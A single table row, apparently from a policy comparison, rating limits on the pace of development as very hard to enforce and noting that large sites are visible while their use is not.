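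| Limits on the pace of development | Very hard | Very hard; large sites are visible, but their use is not |
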